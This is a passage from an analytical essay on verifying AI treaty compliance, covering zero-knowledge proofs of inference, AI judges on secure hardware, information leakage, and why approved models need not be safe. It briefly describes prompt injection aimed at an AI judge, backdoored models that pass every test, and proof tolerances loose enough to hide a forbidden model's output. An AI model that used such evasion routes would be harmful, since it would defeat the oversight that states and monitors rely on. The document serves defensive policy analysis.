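Here *C* is a calculation that both sides know, *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, and *w* includes the model's weights and all the intermediate results. If B has already committed to the weights of an approved model, B can prove that this model produced the answer without letting anyone else handle the weights. A would no longer need computers in a sealed room, so Cankaya treats these proofs as a possible replacement for them.

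The proofs take a lot of computing power. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system from 2024 that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 fragments of text. Without the proof, the same work takes less than a second.

Random sampling makes slow proofs much less of a problem, because B has to prove only the answers that A picks. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long per proof. At that speed, a company with 200,000 chips could set aside 1,000, or 0.5 per cent, and prove about 10,800 answers a day. But the estimate extrapolates a long way from the models that zkLLM tested.

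### FlashProve-Next

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) develops such proofs for a commercial problem. Customers pay for a particular model but can't tell whether the company has switched to a cheaper one. In Song's system, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, answers questions as usual and records the intermediate results. After each answer, it proves a random sample of the steps.

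Song tested the method on a model with only 0.6 billion weights. In the earlier version, proving an answer took about 1,009 times as long as producing it. The newer version cut this to about 103 times, but it also made fewer checks and ran on a more powerful chip, so the method itself accounts for only part of the improvement. The newer version also needed about 100 gigabytes of main memory, a lot for such a small model, and Song has not finished proving that it is fully zero-knowledge.

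The default settings are too lenient for a treaty. A company could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the words in every answer, and still pass. The settings would catch a company that substituted a cheaper model, because almost every step would then be wrong, but a state could let a forbidden model write nearly half of each answer. Reducing the tolerance to 10 per cent would make the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

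Honest operators can also fail the check. Song allows for a small rounding error at each step, but a default setting in PyTorch, an AI programming library, produced larger errors. In one test, 2,268 of 3,024 rows of results from two parts of the model exceeded the limit. Song fixed this by changing the setting, which slowed the model by 1 to 3 per cent. Under a treaty, a mistake like this could make an honest state appear to be cheating.

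### What the proof still reveals

Song lists what someone can learn even if the proof works perfectly:

- the question and the visible answer
- how much hidden reasoning the model did, measured in fragments of text
- how quickly the answer arrived, and whether the system reused stored results
- upper limits on the model's size
- when the company updated the model, and which version answered each question
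- when the service was out of action

Most of this is harmless in Song's setting, because the customer wrote the question and has already read the answer. But a foreign monitor wouldn't already know either. If the cluster served B's armed forces, the questions would be among B's most sensitive secrets, so B would need a different kind of proof that also hid the questions. The dates of updates would also show A how quickly B was improving its models.

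A failed proof can also leak information. If failures depend on the model's hidden calculations, an observer can learn something about those calculations from each failure. Song shows that even if proofs failed for only about one honest answer in a million, someone who sent about a million questions could learn something they shouldn't. Song therefore aims for a system in which proofs of honest answers never fail.

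Song also points out that the proof shows only that the company has a valid record of how the model could have produced the answer. It doesn't show which chips did the work or what else they were doing. To support the claim that the cluster ran *only* approved models, B would still need the taps, so that A could choose what to check from all the traffic instead of from the answers B was willing to prove.

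### When the check needs a human judge

Zero-knowledge proofs work for calculations, but some checks depend on an expert's opinion or an experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can keep the details secret in every check of this kind.

One example is a company that has used AI to design a drug and wants to convince a partner that it works without revealing the molecule's structure. In a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every laboratory test, the company claims that one row contains only passes. The partner can't rely on the company's account of the results, because the company could invent a row of passes for any molecule. The partner would have to get the results directly from the laboratory, but it can't request them without knowing which molecule to name, and that is what the company wants to keep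 secret.

The proof rules out a general-purpose method that works for every check. But it assumes that the test results are random, so that nobody can predict one from another. Real results often follow patterns, so some checks may not reveal everything.

Chiesa and colleagues also propose a workaround in which the laboratory digitally signs each result. The company can then prove, without revealing the molecule, that it holds passing results signed by the laboratory. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and the partner has to trust it to sign only real results.

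A could check B's cluster against the list of approved models in zero knowledge, because comparing a model with a list is an ordinary calculation. If the agreement also forbids using approved models for disinformation, someone has to judge whether a set of messages is propaganda or advertising. An expert could read them and sign a verdict, but A and B would find the expert as hard to trust as a neutral inspector.

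An AI judge could read the records instead. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a judge that runs on secure hardware and answers questions about private files with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The system limits the number of questions so that the answers reveal at most about 80 bits per session. With four possible answers, each reveals at most two bits, which allows roughly 40 questions.

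Eighty bits holds only ten characters of text, but one session a day would allow about 3,650 characters a year. That is more than a page, which is enough space for some training secrets. As with the information barriers for warheads, B would need to approve the questions as well as limit their number.

B could also try to fool the judge by hiding instructions for it in the files, which is called prompt injection. Nobody yet knows how well such judges would resist these attacks from a state that could practise on a copy of the judge.

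### Can B see what A has collected?

A rival's promise to ignore collateral information offers little assurance. Filterability, as Daley defines it, would therefore both separate out the answer about compliance and let the inspected state check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Designers would also have to test how much information leaks when a monitor asks many questions or combines the answers with other data.

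Cankaya's system does quite well by this standard. B can recalculate every hash that leaves the building, keeps the original records, and gets the same verdict as A. But B can't stop A from studying the pattern of the hashes. If each one covers a fixed amount of traffic, and the cluster produces 2 million on Monday and 6 million on Tuesday, A knows the traffic has tripled. B could hide this by sending dummy traffic at quiet times, but it would have to pay for the extra capacity and explain the dummy traffic whenever A picked some of it to check.

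B's list of what each batch contains creates a similar problem. If B tells A which hashes represent answers and which represent file downloads, A can ask for more useful samples. But A will also learn how B's use of the cluster changes from week to week.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) comes close to what Daley wants, on a small scale. It describes a service on secure hardware that tells users exactly what information about them it sends to the company running it. In a test, the system sent the company an investigation report only after declaring it to the user, and the text it sent exactly matched the text it had declared. The user could check what the system had sent, but depended on the judgement of the AI model that wrote the report to leave out their secret, which it did in this test.

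Records of the checking process can also leak information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a method in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge. It finds that completely accurate transcripts can gradually give away hidden information, and that exchanges can also give it away when one side breaks them off. Restricting who reads the transcripts or keeping the exchanges short would help, but either might make the judge's decisions less accurate.

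Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured how much information leaked in six limited verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. With such measurements, B could compare two designs by how much they leak. But as Daley points out, success on six separate tasks doesn't show that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state. Such a system also couldn't control what A learns from its satellites and spies.

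### From approved to safe

Even perfect proof that B ran only approved models would not show that those models were safe. The proof only matches each model to a list, and someone still has to decide which models belong on it. Baker and colleagues make the same point about other rules. A state might prove that a model's training compute or its score on a test of dangerous abilities was below a set limit, but someone else has to work out whether that limit prevents the harm.

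MIRI says that as of 2026 AI models' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A model could also contain a backdoor that changes its behavior only when it receives a particular signal. Such a model might pass every test, be added to the approved list and match its hash at every check. Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem because, as Fujimoto and Benz note, methods for working out what a neural network is doing can't provide evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

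Many claims about AI are also too vague to prove. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 developers had made about their models in public documents. Readers could directly verify only 21 per cent of them using the information the developers had released. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to the material needed to repeat them. "Our model is safe" would fail for the same reasons. "This cluster only ran approved models" is much more precise, but A and B would still have to agree on whether a model that B had slightly retrained since its approval counted as the same one. Changing even a single weight would change the model's hash.

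Intentions are even harder to prove. B could use an approved model to find software flaws, either to fix them in its own systems or to attack A's, and the calculations might be almost identical. B could also follow every rule for a year while building up chips and staff in preparation for leaving the agreement. Records of what B's chips have done would help A notice when B's behaviour changed, but they can't show what B's leaders plan to do next.
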